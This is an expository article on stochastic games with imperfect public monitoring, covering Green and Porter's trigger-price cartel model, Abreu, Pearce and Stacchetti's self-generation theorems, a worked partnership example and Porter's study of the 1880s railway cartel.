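# Stochastic games with imperfect monitoring and the Abreu–Pearce–Stacchetti method

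## Repeated games, public signals and changing states

A stochastic game with imperfect monitoring models a long-run relationship in which the players cannot observe one another's actions exactly and their circumstances may change over time. Examples include firms that sell into the same market under unpredictable demand, and business partners who see whether a project succeeded but not how hard the other one worked. If circumstances never change, the model reduces to a repeated game with imperfect monitoring, and most of the theory began with that simpler case.

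Repetition lets players reward or punish one another later for what seems to have happened today. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, slides for a graduate course at MIT, gives three conditions for this to work. The players must be patient enough to care about the future, they must have enough information for rewards and punishments to depend on what people did, and punishing must be in the punishers' own interest when the time comes. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti worked out, in two papers of 1986 and 1990, how to find the payoffs that players can reach under these constraints.

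### The stage game and its payoffs

The one-period game that the players repeat is the stage game. It has N players. Each player i picks an action aᵢ from a finite set, and the resulting action profile a (one action for each player) gives player i the payoff uᵢ(a). Play goes on for periods t = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Players discount the future by a factor δ between 0 and 1, and player i's payoff in the whole repeated game is

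(1 − δ) Σₜ δᵗ⁻¹ uᵢ(aₜ).

The factor (1 − δ) makes the weights on all periods add up to one. A player who receives 2 in every period therefore has a repeated-game payoff of 2, whatever δ is, and one can compare long-run payoffs directly with single-period payoffs. A player's repeated-game payoff is then (1 − δ) times today's payoff plus δ times the continuation payoff, which is the average discounted payoff the player expects from tomorrow on. At δ = 0.9, today's payoff has a weight of one tenth.

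In Wolitzky's example, two partners each choose every period whether to work or shirk. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the partner who chooses the row.

| | Other works | Other shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Shirk** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each partner gets 1 more from shirking than from working, whatever the other does, so in a single period both shirk and get 0, although both would prefer (2, 2).

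A pair of payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the four pairs in the table. Not every feasible pair is a plausible long-run outcome, because a player can always secure something alone. The minmax payoff is the lowest level to which the others can hold a player who foresees what they will do and makes the best reply:

min over the others' (possibly random) actions, of the max over aᵢ, of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

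where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i. In the partnership the worst that one partner can do to the other is to shirk, and the best reply is to shirk too, so the minmax payoff is 0. Payoffs that give every player at least the minmax are individually rational. The feasible and individually rational pairs here fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3). The partners would reach the lopsided corner (8/3, 0) if both worked a third of the time and the second partner worked alone for the rest. A folk theorem is a result that sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to any point of such a region in equilibrium.

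### What the players see

How much of this region the players can reach depends on what they learn about past actions. Two petrol stations that post their prices on large boards along the same road have perfect monitoring, because each sees exactly what the other did. Monitoring is public when all players see the same signal and their actions affect only its probabilities. The standard example comes from Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Each firm privately chooses how much to produce, and then all firms observe the same market price. That price depends on total output and a random shock to demand, so a low price may result from a rival's overproduction or from weak demand.

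Under private monitoring, each player sees a signal that the others do not. For example, firms may be able to offer customers secret discounts, with each firm observing only its own sales. Stigler's *Theory of Oligopoly* (1964, reprinted in 2010) examines this situation and treats the policing of a collusive agreement as a problem in the theory of information. Players with private signals may disagree about what has happened so far, which seriously hinders the methods described here.

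In the partnership game, the signal is public and is either good or bad. The good signal appears with probability p if both partners work, q if exactly one works, and r if neither does, with 0 < r < q < p < 1. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Then a bad signal appears one time in ten even when both partners work. If exactly one partner shirks, the probability of a bad signal is the same whichever partner it is.

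The numbers in the table are average payoffs. The payoff a partner actually receives depends only on that partner's own action and the signal, so it carries no information about the other's action beyond the signal itself. If partners received the amounts in the table, one who worked and got −1 instead of 2 would know at once that the other had shirked, and the signal would be irrelevant. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) gives payoffs of this kind for a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different numbers. The same calculation for the partnership gives the following payoffs.

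| Own action | Income after a good signal | Income after a bad signal | With p, q, r = 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 2 + 3(1 − p)/(p − q) | 2 − 3p/(p − q) | 3 or −7 |
| Shirk | 3(1 − r)/(q − r) | −3r/(q − r) | 7 or −3 |

If both work, each expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−7) = 2, as the table of the stage game requires. A partner who works alone expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−7) = −1. This construction is possible whenever the signal distribution has enough variation (here, whenever p, q and r all differ), and economists often leave it implicit. Wolitzky warns that when theorists ask what would happen if the signal became more precise, they usually hold the average payoffs fixed, which implicitly changes the incomes behind them.

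### Public strategies and perfect public equilibrium

At the start of each period, a player knows all past signals and their own past actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, based on this knowledge. A public strategy uses only the signals. For example, "work until the first bad signal, then shirk forever" is a public strategy, but "shirk if I shirked last time" is not, because it depends on the player's own past action.

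A perfect public equilibrium (PPE) is a set of public strategies, one for each player, that are mutual best responses from every public history onward. The more familiar idea of subgame perfection requires equilibrium play in every part of the game that can be treated as a game of its own. When actions are hidden, there are usually no such parts to check, because the players never all know everything that has happened. But if nobody's behaviour depends on hidden actions, it is enough to check play from each public history. With perfect monitoring, PPE and subgame perfection coincide.

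Restricting players to public strategies is less limiting than it looks. If one partner uses a public strategy, her future behaviour depends only on the signals, which both partners have seen. Once the signals are known, whether the other partner actually worked in an earlier period has no further effect on her behaviour or on the payoffs still to come. He therefore always has a public strategy among his best replies, and he loses nothing by using it.

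Sequential equilibrium, the usual standard for games with hidden actions, requires each player to act optimally at every point given beliefs that fit the strategies. Every sequential equilibrium in pure strategies (ones without deliberate randomising) has a PPE that produces the same outcomes, even if the original strategies are not public. Wolitzky shows this period by period. In a pure equilibrium, a player has a definite first action, a′. Her plan for the second period may depend on both her first action and the first signal. Wolitzky replaces it with the plan she would follow after a′ and that signal, whatever she in fact did. Since she plays a′ in equilibrium, the probabilities of all outcomes stay the same. Repeating the replacement for every later period, and then for every player, leaves only public strategies.

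The argument fails when players randomise. Suppose both partners toss a fair coin each period to decide whether to work, and the signal is bad. With the probabilities above, a partner who worked should put the chance that the other shirked at 80 percent, while a partner who shirked should put it at about 64 percent. Each partner's own action is now evidence about the other's. If one player acts on this private evidence, the other can gain by doing the same, and in some games this supports outcomes that no PPE can reach. How much weight these extra equilibria deserve is a matter of judgement. They require players to be exactly indifferent between several actions, which *(Ab)using Indifference* (2026) argues is fragile. Once players have small private preferences of a generic kind, every pure perfect Bayesian equilibrium (a close relative of sequential equilibrium) is a PPE, where "pure" means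 that players do not condition their actions on those preferences. This holds even when players receive private signals as well as the public one.

The main attraction of PPE is practical. Mailath and Morris, in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, point out that equilibria with real intertemporal incentives are straightforward to construct when continuation play depends only on public history. After any public history, the rest of a PPE is itself a PPE of the same game, so the players face a problem of the same form in every period.

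The one-shot deviation principle makes it possible to check that a strategy is a best reply without comparing it with every alternative plan over an infinite future. It is enough to check that no player, after any public history, can gain by departing from the strategy for one period and then returning to it. To see why, suppose that some longer plan of departures brought a gain. Payoffs are bounded and discounted, so payoffs in the distant future matter little, and a version of the plan that stops at some finite date must also bring a gain. The last departure in that shorter plan is either profitable by itself, in which case a one-period check would detect it, or can be dropped at no loss, in which case the same reasoning applies to the departure before it. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, applies the principle to a strategy with several phases, comparing compliance with a single departure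 at every stage of each phase.

For the partnership the check comes down to one line. Say both are supposed to work today, and a partner's continuation payoff will be w(good) or w(bad) depending on the signal. Shirking gains 1 today, with weight 1 − δ, and lowers the probability of the good signal from p to q. Working is therefore a best reply exactly when

δ (p − q) [w(good) − w(bad)] ≥ 1 − δ.

At δ = 0.9 and with the probabilities above, the two continuation payoffs must differ by at least 0.37. We have not yet shown that the remaining game has two equilibria whose payoffs differ by that much, and most of the theory deals with versions of this problem.

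### When circumstances change

So far the partners have faced the same payoff table every period. Lloyd Shapley removed that limitation in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe his paper as the source of the first general dynamic model of a game. In a stochastic game, all players observe a state, written ω, at the start of each period. Payoffs depend on the state as well as on actions, and actions can influence the next state. The state might be a firm's accumulated know-how, a stock of capital or the strength of demand.

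Shapley's games were narrower than modern ones. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* describes them as having two players with exactly opposed interests, finitely many states and actions, and a positive chance of ending at every step. This chance of ending has the same effect as discounting in other models. Shapley proved that each player has an optimal stationary strategy, which depends only on the current state.

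The version with hidden actions comes from Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*. When the state is ω and the players choose the profile a, the probability that they observe signal y and that the next state is ω′ is

π^ω(y, ω′ | a).

The signal and the next state need a joint probability because they may be correlated. Suppose the partners own a machine that is either sound or worn, that a worn machine lowers everyone's payoff by 1, and that the machine is more likely to stay sound if both work. A bad result and a worn machine may then tend to occur together, and the machine's condition provides further evidence about the partners' actions. A public history now consists of past states and past signals, and the definition of PPE is otherwise unchanged. A repeated game is the special case with a single state.

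A Markov strategy depends only on the current state, and a PPE in Markov strategies is called a Markov perfect equilibrium. If everyone else plays a Markov strategy, each player has a best reply that is also Markov. Since a Markov perfect equilibrium always exists in these finite games, there is always at least one PPE in which all players ignore the signal, though its payoffs can be poor. The original partnership has only one state, so Markov players must repeat an equilibrium of the stage game; they shirk forever and get 0. With the machine, a Markov player might work to keep it sound, but would never respond to a bad signal itself. The difference between the Markov payoffs and the best PPE payoffs is what the players gain from using history.

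### From cartels to a general theory

The theory of public monitoring grew out of the study of cartels. In earlier formal models of collusion, firms faced no uncertainty, and the threat of punishment deterred cheating so well that no firm ever had to carry it out. Green and Porter took up Stigler's concern with information and made the market price noisy. In their equilibrium, firms hold output down until the price falls below a trigger, which starts a price war. Price wars therefore occur from time to time even though no firm has cheated. Levin notes that this equilibrium is a perfect public equilibrium (PPE), a term introduced later, because outputs depend only on past prices.

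Green and Porter had studied one simple family of strategies. In *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti looked for the best collusive scheme in the same kind of market, restricting attention to strongly symmetric equilibria, in which all firms take the same action after every history. Their second paper, *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), dealt with pure-strategy sequential equilibria in general and shifted the analysis from strategies to self-sustaining sets of payoffs.

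In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed that noisy signals need not prevent patient players from achieving nearly efficient payoffs. Their central condition is that for any two players there are action profiles from which no deviation by one produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by the other. The partnership fails this condition because a bad signal is equally likely whichever partner deviates. In the same year, Fudenberg and Levine showed that the payoffs of very patient players can be found by solving a collection of static optimisation problems.

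Prajit Dutta proved a folk theorem in 1995 for stochastic games in which players observe one another's actions. In 2009, two groups independently proved folk theorems for stochastic games with noisy public signals. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's theorem covers games in which no single player can prevent any state from recurring. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues proved theirs under somewhat weaker conditions on the signals, in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2011). They also gave an algorithm for finding the limiting set of PPE payoffs as δ approaches 1, which works even in games where the folk theorem fails.

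## The cost of noise when players punish together

In Green and Porter's cartel, the firms see only a noisy market price. They agree on restricted outputs and a trigger price. When the price falls below the trigger, every firm switches to its Cournot output, which maximizes its current profit given the others' Cournot outputs. This price war lasts T − 1 periods, whatever the price does, and then the firms return to the restricted outputs.

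Let γ be a firm's expected profit in a collusive period, d its expected profit in a period of price war, and F the probability that the price falls below the trigger in a collusive period. Converted into average payoffs, Green and Porter's formula for the value of the scheme to a firm is

d + (γ − d) × (1 − δ) / [1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)F].

The fraction is the share of discounted time that the firms spend colluding. It equals 1 if price wars never happen and falls as they become more likely or last longer. A firm that produces more than its agreed share earns a higher γ but also raises F, and in equilibrium the two effects balance at the agreed output.

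### Why there are price wars although nobody cheats

In this equilibrium no firm ever overproduces. Each firm can work out that its rivals do best by complying, so when the price falls, they all know that weak demand is the cause. They still start a price war, because once the others produce their Cournot outputs, a firm can only lose by producing anything else. If firms ignored low prices because they knew that weak demand was the cause, overproducing would carry no risk, and every firm would do it.

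Under noisy monitoring, a price that is likely after cheating can also occur when every firm complies. If the firms attach a penalty to such a price, they will sometimes suffer it even though no one cheated.

The firms can't avoid losing some profit to price wars, but they can choose the trigger price and how long the wars last. According to Levin, a lower trigger price makes wars rarer but cheating more tempting, while longer wars deter cheating better but waste more profit. Green and Porter add that the best cartel of this kind produces more than the monopoly output. Ellison (2022), in a lecture at MIT, explains that a small cut from the monopoly price costs the firms almost nothing but immediately makes cheating less attractive, so they can manage with fewer or shorter wars.

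In Green and Porter's model, a working cartel produces prices that repeatedly collapse and recover. This changed how economists interpret price wars. They had previously taken this pattern as a sign that attempts at collusion kept failing, which left little need for the authorities to step in.

### The best symmetric cartel

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) showed that the best symmetric equilibrium is no more complicated than a trigger strategy. Firms only ever produce one of two quantities. They produce the first as long as the price stays in one set, and change to the second when it leaves that set. They switch back when the price leaves a second set.

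The firms' continuation payoffs are therefore always at one of two extremes, because after each period they either restart the best symmetric equilibrium or begin the worst one. David Pearce explained why in a 1992 survey, quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010). A milder punishment has to be triggered by a wider range of prices, which is a poorer test of whether someone cheated.

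Suppose, for example, that a "very low" price occurs 5 percent of the time if all firms comply and 25 percent of the time if one overproduces. A "fairly low" price occurs 15 percent of the time under compliance and 25 percent under overproduction. To deter cheating, overproduction must carry an expected future loss of 1.

- If they punish both prices equally, overproduction raises the chance of punishment by 30 percentage points, so each punishment must cost 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. Firms that comply suffer it 20 percent of the time, at an expected cost of 0.67.
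- If they punish only the very low price, each punishment must cost 1/0.2 = 5. Compliant firms suffer it only 5 percent of the time, and the expected cost is 0.25.

The harsher scheme costs the firms less, provided that some equilibrium is bad enough to impose a loss of 5. The firms therefore want to punish with the worst equilibrium available, and only after the prices that point most strongly to cheating. Porter had found something similar when he searched for the best trigger strategy. According to Pearce, it was often optimal never to return to collusion.

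The worst equilibrium may be worse for firms than Cournot competition. If the quantity set for a price war is larger than a firm would choose for itself, firms are tempted to produce too little, which pushes the price up. The war therefore continues after a high price and ends after a low one. Abreu and his co-authors later generalized this result about extreme payoffs to equilibria that need not be symmetric.

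### Solving the partnership game

The same reasoning gives an exact answer for the partnership game. In a strongly symmetric equilibrium the partners always act alike, so their continuation payoffs are equal. The worst such payoff is 0, which they get by shirking forever. To find the best one, v, Wolitzky uses a strategy called tolerant grim trigger. Both partners start by working and keep working after every good signal. After a bad signal, a public random draw determines whether they keep working, with probability φ, or both shirk forever, with probability 1 − φ.

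While cooperation lasts, the payoff satisfies

v = 2(1 − δ) + δ[p v + (1 − p) φ v].

A partner who shirks once gets 3 today instead of 2, but the chance of a good signal drops from p to q. Working is a best reply if

v ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ[q v + (1 − q) φ v].

A higher φ makes cooperation last longer and so raises v, but it weakens the deterrent. The best φ is the highest one that still satisfies the second condition, which then holds with equality. Subtracting one line from the other gives

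δ (p − q)(1 − φ) v = 1 − δ.

Here (1 − φ)v is the average loss from a bad signal, and p − q is how much likelier shirking makes that loss. The first equation can also be written as v = 2(1 − δ) + δv − δ(1 − p)(1 − φ)v. Substituting for (1 − φ)v and dividing by 1 − δ leaves

v = 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

Putting this value back into the previous equation gives the probability of forgiveness:

φ = [δ(3p − 2q) − 1] / [δ(3p − 2q − 1)].

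Since φ cannot be negative, the equilibrium exists only if δ(3p − 2q) ≥ 1. When the two sides are equal, φ is 0 and the partners stop after the first bad signal. This is ordinary grim trigger, which is an equilibrium under the same condition.

If p = 0.9 as before but q = 0.5, one partner's shirking raises the chance of a bad signal from 10 to 50 percent. Then v = 2 − 0.1/0.4 = 1.75. The partners can cooperate if δ is at least 1/1.7 ≈ 0.588, and at δ = 0.9 they forgive a bad signal with probability 0.84. If shirking raised the chance of a bad signal only from 10 to 15 percent, 3p − 2q would equal 1, and the partners could not cooperate however patient they were.

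No other strongly symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies does better. Let v now stand for the best payoff in any such equilibrium, and suppose it is above 0. The partners must work in the first period, since if they shirked they would get 0 today and at most v afterwards, which averages to less than v. To make working worthwhile, the continuation payoff after a bad signal must be lower than after a good one by at least (1 − δ)/[δ(p − q)]. The payoff after a good signal cannot exceed v. Together these facts give

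v ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δv − (1 − p)(1 − δ)/(p − q),

which rearranges to v ≤ 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q). Tolerant grim trigger reaches this limit.

Wolitzky points out that the partners could shirk for a limited time after every bad signal, as in Green and Porter's price wars, instead of relying on a random draw or a permanent breakdown. At δ = 0.9, one period of shirking is too short to deter cheating, but two periods are enough. The partners then get about 1.71, slightly below 1.75 because two whole periods are a little more punishment than they need.

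### Why patience does not raise the payoff

The discount factor does not appear in the formula for v, so once the partners are patient enough to cooperate at all, more patience does not raise their payoff. It stays well below the efficient payoff of 2. The folk theorem therefore fails for strongly symmetric equilibria.

Measured in units of today's payoff, shirking gains 1 now and makes a bad signal 40 percentage points more likely. To deter shirking, a bad signal must therefore reduce each partner's present value by 1/0.4 = 2.5. Even when both work, they see a bad signal one time in ten, so each period of cooperation carries an expected loss of 0.25, which lowers the payoff from 2 to 1.75. More patient partners lose more when cooperation ends, so they can end it less often and still deter shirking. These two changes cancel exactly, so the expected loss stays at 0.25.

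Ordinary grim trigger does not make this adjustment. Setting φ = 0 in the first equation gives a payoff of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δp), which falls to 0 as δ approaches 1. Cooperation lasts ten periods on average however patient the partners are, and very patient partners give those periods almost no weight compared with the endless shirking that follows.

| δ | Chance of forgiving a bad signal (φ) | Average length of cooperation, in periods | Payoff from tolerant grim trigger | Payoff from ordinary grim trigger |
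|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.588 | 0 | 10 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 16 | 1.75 | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 63 | 1.75 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 693 | 1.75 | 0.18 |

Better information reduces the loss, which depends on the ratio (p − q)/(1 − p). This is the increase in the chance of a bad signal when someone shirks, divided by the chance of a false alarm. In this example the ratio is 4 and the loss is one quarter. With the earlier value of q = 0.6 the ratio is 3, and v falls to 1.67. If false alarms occurred only 1 percent of the time and q were still 0.5, v would be 1.98.

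The loss arises because both partners' payoffs fall after a bad signal. If the signal showed which partner had probably shirked, they could shift payoff from that partner to the other instead of reducing the total.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Green and Porter's model predicts that a cartel's prices will alternate between two levels without any visible change in cost or demand. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, looked for this pattern in the records of the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that set the rates for carrying grain and other freight from Chicago to the East Coast. Such cartels were still legal. The committee began with three railways and later had as many as five. Its organiser, Albert Fink, was hired by the railways and paid people to count the loaded wagons leaving Chicago.

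The data cover 328 weeks from January 1880 to April 1886. For each week Porter had the official rate, the tonnage of grain shipped, whether the Great Lakes were open to ships, and whether the press reported a price war. Leaving aside controls for the season and for changes in the cartel's membership and routes, the model has one equation for demand and one for pricing:

log Q = α₀ − α₁ log P + α₂ L + u₁

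log P = β₀ + β₁ log Q + β₂ I + u₂

Q is the quantity shipped, P is the rate, and u₁ and u₂ are random shocks. L is 1 when the lakes are open, and I is 1 when the railways are colluding. Open lakes take traffic away from the railways without directly changing how the railways set prices, which lets Porter estimate the pricing equation. A switch between collusion and price war changes the rate without directly changing how much shippers want to send, which lets him estimate demand.

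Porter first estimated the model with the press reports as the measure of I. He then treated I as unknown and used the data to sort the weeks into two regimes, which required assuming normally distributed shocks. He rejected the hypothesis of a single regime. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) replicated both versions. Other things equal, collusion raised the rate by about 44 percent when the regimes came from the press reports and by about 87 percent when they were estimated. A 1 percent rise in the rate reduced shipments by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. *Switching Regression* (Lee and Porter, 1984) allowed for errors in the reported regimes and again found price wars with significantly lower rates.

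How close the railways came to monopoly pricing is less certain. Ellison (2022), in the lecture slides *Dynamic Competition*, summarises Porter's results with an index that is 0 when firms price at cost and 1 when they price like a monopolist. If the railways priced at cost during the price wars, which took up about 28 percent of the weeks, the index for the collusive weeks is 0.34, roughly what three equal firms would reach under ordinary Cournot competition. In Ellison's own estimates, demand is more responsive to price and the index is 0.85. The rate rises by a similar amount in both cases, but a monopolist would choose a smaller markup when demand is more responsive, so the same markup is closer to the monopoly level.

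Finding two price levels does not establish Green and Porter's mechanism. Porter's estimation treated each week's regime as an independent draw, so it could not show whether price wars came in spells or what triggered them. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, let the probability of collusion next week depend on this week's regime and on events that might have aroused suspicion, such as an unusually large market share for one railway. He also let demand shocks persist from week to week.

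Price wars came in continuous spells. They were more likely after one railway had taken an unusually large share and after demand had been unexpectedly low, as the theory predicts. But the effects were only marginally significant, and Ellison found them too weak to deter cheating. In the partnership's terms, p − q was too small given the size of the punishment. He also found signs of secret price cuts, which should not occur in an equilibrium where every firm complies. In later slides, he suggests that the cartel may have been poorly designed, but also that he may have missed a stronger trigger or dated the wars wrongly. He found little support in the same data for a rival theory by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, in which booms make cheating more tempting.

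Mariuzzo and Walsh compared grain futures in New York with the prices that followed, and found that unexpected price movements preceded the cartel's unstable periods. No railway caused these movements, which fits the idea of price wars without cheating. They are more sceptical of Ellison's evidence on market shares than he is in his slides, and describe it as slight. *The JEC Revisited* argues instead that heavy debts made the railways worse at sustaining an agreement. Its evidence is a comparison with a cartel of express companies, all creditors, which had no breakdowns in the same period. Debt could explain why the railway cartel was fragile, but not why a price war began in a particular week.

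In Green and Porter's model, the price is public and outputs are hidden. They thought that the rail freight industry fitted their assumptions quite well, but Fink's wagon counts made each railway's shipments visible, while its discounts to customers were secret. The official rates in Porter's data do not include these discounts. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study collusion with public quantities and private prices, and note that Stigler originally had this case in mind. A cartel that can see each member's shipments has some evidence about who cheated, so it need not always punish everyone.

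## Self-generation: finding equilibrium payoffs from promises about the future

Players who can tell who probably cheated can punish one and reward another, which gives them many more possible schemes than partners who always act alike. Searching through all these schemes directly is hopeless because a strategy must specify an action after every possible sequence of signals, and with two signals there are more than a million sequences after 20 periods. In their 1990 paper, Abreu and colleagues searched through payoffs instead. When a player chooses an action today, the only part of the future that matters is the continuation payoff after each signal. One can treat these payoffs as promises and ask which ones the players can keep.

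Levin compares the problem to an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries and therefore promises pay that depends on results. A court can enforce that promise, but a repeated game has no court and no money, so players can promise only how they will play later. A promised payoff is therefore credible only if it is the payoff of an equilibrium that starts next period.

### Enforceable actions and the operator B

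Let π(y | a) be the probability of the public signal y when the players choose the action profile a. Let W be a set of payoff vectors, each of which lists one payoff per player. Suppose that W contains all the promises available for tomorrow, and that w(y) is the promise that follows signal y. The profile a is enforceable on W if one can choose promises w(y) from W such that, for every player i and every other action aᵢ′,

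(1 − δ) uᵢ(a) + δ Σ π(y | a) wᵢ(y) ≥ (1 − δ) uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) + δ Σ π(y | aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) wᵢ(y),

where the sums run over all signals. The left side is player i's payoff from complying, and the right side is the payoff from choosing aᵢ′ while the others comply. The promises are the same on both sides. A deviation changes only today's payoff and the probabilities of the signals.

A payoff vector v is decomposable on W if there are a profile a and promises w that enforce it such that

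v = (1 − δ) u(a) + δ Σ π(y | a) w(y).

This promise-keeping equation requires today's payoff and the expected promise to average out to v. For example, if two partners are each to get 1.75 at δ = 0.9 and each earns 2 today, the promises for tomorrow must average 1.72. If players randomise today, u and π become expected values, and every action a player might use must be a best reply.

The operator B collects all the payoffs that players can produce in this way:

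B(δ, W) = {v : v is decomposable on W}.

The operator B turns the set of promises available for tomorrow into the set of payoffs available today. If the players can also observe a public random draw before they act, they can reach any weighted average of these payoffs. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (Karabegovic, 2024) therefore defines B to include all such averages.

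Karabegovic points out that B resembles the Bellman operator, which economists use to solve problems where a single person makes decisions over time. The Bellman operator starts from a guess at the value of each future situation and calculates the value of each situation today if the decision-maker chooses well. Discounting shrinks any error in the guess by the factor δ each round, so repeating the calculation leads to the same answer whatever the initial guess.

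B works on sets of payoff vectors because several players have to be satisfied at once and a game usually has many equilibria. B may also have several fixed points, meaning sets W for which B(δ, W) = W. In the partnership game, if (0, 0) is the only available promise, the signal has no effect on future payoffs, so both partners shirk and get (0, 0). The set containing only (0, 0) is therefore a fixed point at every δ, even when the partners could sustain cooperation with a larger set of promises.

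### The two central theorems

Let E(δ) be the set of all PPE payoffs. The theorem that Abreu and his co-authors called factorisation is

E(δ) = B(δ, E(δ)).

To prove it, take any PPE and let v be its payoff vector. The players choose some profile in the first period, and each signal leads to some continuation payoff. Since the rest of a PPE is a PPE, all these continuation payoffs are in E(δ). No player wants to deviate in the first period, so the continuation payoffs enforce the first-period profile. Hence v is in B(δ, E(δ)).

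For the other direction, suppose that a profile a and promises from E(δ) decompose v. The players can play a today and then, after each signal, follow a PPE that delivers the promised payoff. Nobody gains by deviating today, because the promises enforce a, or later, because play is then a PPE. The whole plan is therefore a PPE with payoff v.

Self-generation helps to find E(δ), which factorisation only describes. A set W is self-generating if W ⊂ B(δ, W), which means that players can produce every payoff in W with promises of future payoffs that are also in W. The second theorem is that every bounded self-generating set lies inside E(δ).

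The proof starts with any v in W and builds an equilibrium one period at a time. Since v is decomposable on W, there is a profile for the first period and a promise in W for each signal. Once the players see the signal, the promise for that signal becomes their new target. This target is in W, so it is also decomposable, which gives a profile for the second period and a new set of promises. Repeating this step specifies what each player should do after every public history.

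It remains to check that this plan yields v and that no player wants to deviate from it. For any T, v equals the expected discounted payoffs from the first T periods plus δᵀ times the expected promise at that point. If W is bounded, the second term goes to zero as T grows, so the expected discounted payoffs add up to v. The promises ensure that no player can gain by deviating for a single period, and by the one-shot deviation principle, no player can gain from a longer deviation either.

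Without boundedness, the partners could "generate" a payoff of 5 each, which is more than anyone can earn in the stage game. At δ = 0.9, they shirk today, get 0, and promise themselves 5/0.9 ≈ 5.56 tomorrow. Tomorrow they shirk again and raise the promise to 6.17. The promise-keeping equation holds in every period, and nobody wants to work because the promise does not depend on the signal. But the partners shirk forever and get 0. The promise grows by a factor of 1/δ each period, which exactly offsets discounting, so its present value stays at 5 although nobody ever receives it. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, excludes such schemes by defining self-generation only for sets of feasible payoffs, which are always bounded.

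Together, the two theorems show that E(δ) is the largest bounded self-generating set. They also show that if W is bounded and self-generating, every payoff in B(δ, W) is an equilibrium payoff, even if it is not in W.

Decomposition can also rule payoffs out. Ali asks students to show that no self-generating set in a particular game contains the pair (−3, −3), where each player's minmax payoff is −2. In general, let m be the infimum of player i's payoffs in a bounded self-generating set. By playing a best reply today, player i secures at least the minmax payoff now and a promise of at least m for tomorrow. So m is at least (1 − δ) times the minmax plus δm, and hence at least the minmax. In the partnership, therefore, no threat to hold a partner below 0 is credible.

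Levin uses a similar argument to show that noise usually rules out exact efficiency. Suppose the partners could get (2, 2) in equilibrium. This pair is a corner of the feasible set, so no average of other feasible payoffs equals it. Both partners would have to work today, and the promise would have to be (2, 2) after either a good or a bad signal. A partner who shirked would then gain 1 today and lose nothing later. The argument requires every signal to have a positive probability when both work. If one signal could occur only after someone had shirked, the partners could punish after that signal without ever suffering the punishment in equilibrium.

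### Testing a set under perfect monitoring

Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which players see each other's actions. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Levin tests the set W = {(0, 0), (1, 1)}.

To generate the payoff pair (0, 0), both players defect and are promised (0, 0) whatever they do. A player who cooperated alone would lose 1 today without changing the promised payoffs, so these promises enforce defection.

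To get the payoff (1, 1), both players cooperate. The promised future payoff is (1, 1) if both cooperated and (0, 0) otherwise. Cooperating is worth (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 1 = 1, and defecting is worth (1 − δ) × 2 + δ × 0 = 2(1 − δ). Cooperation is enforceable if 1 ≥ 2(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

If δ is below 1/2, W is not self-generating. The payoffs in (1, 1) add up to 2, which players can reach only if both cooperate today and get (1, 1) again tomorrow. The harshest promise in W for a defector is a payoff of 0, and at these values of δ even that is too weak to deter defection.

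The equilibrium that the proof constructs from this set is grim trigger, although the set contains nothing but two payoff pairs.

Levin also sets the exercise of showing that (3/2, 0) is in B(δ, W) when δ = 1/2, and Xu (2025) uses it too in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 9*. In the solution, the first player defects today while the second cooperates, which gives (2, −1). The players are promised (1, 1) if they both do as planned and (0, 0) if not. Today's payoff and the promised payoff have equal weight, so they average to (3/2, 0). The second player gets 0 whether she cooperates or defects, so she is willing to cooperate. Hence (3/2, 0) is an equilibrium payoff although it is not in W.

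### Testing a set with noisy signals

In the partnership, the good signal has probability p = 0.9 if both partners work and q = 0.5 if one shirks. The best strongly symmetric payoff is 1.75. We consider the segment of equal payoffs from (0, 0) to (1.75, 1.75), with δ = 0.9.

If both partners are to work, the promise after a good signal must exceed the promise after a bad one by at least 0.1/(0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.278. Let g be the promise after a good signal and g − 0.278 the promise after a bad one. The partners then get

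0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (g − 0.1 × 0.278) = 0.175 + 0.9g.

Both promises must lie on the segment, so g can be anything from 0.278 to 1.75. If both players work today, they can therefore get any payoff from 0.425 to 1.75. If both shirk and the promise is c after either signal, they get 0.9c, which can be anything from 0 to 1.575. Together the two ranges cover the segment, so it is self-generating, and each of its points is a PPE payoff.

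The segment can't be any longer. If it ended at (1.8, 1.8), the highest payoff partners could generate with promises from it would be 0.175 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.795, just short of the required 1.8.

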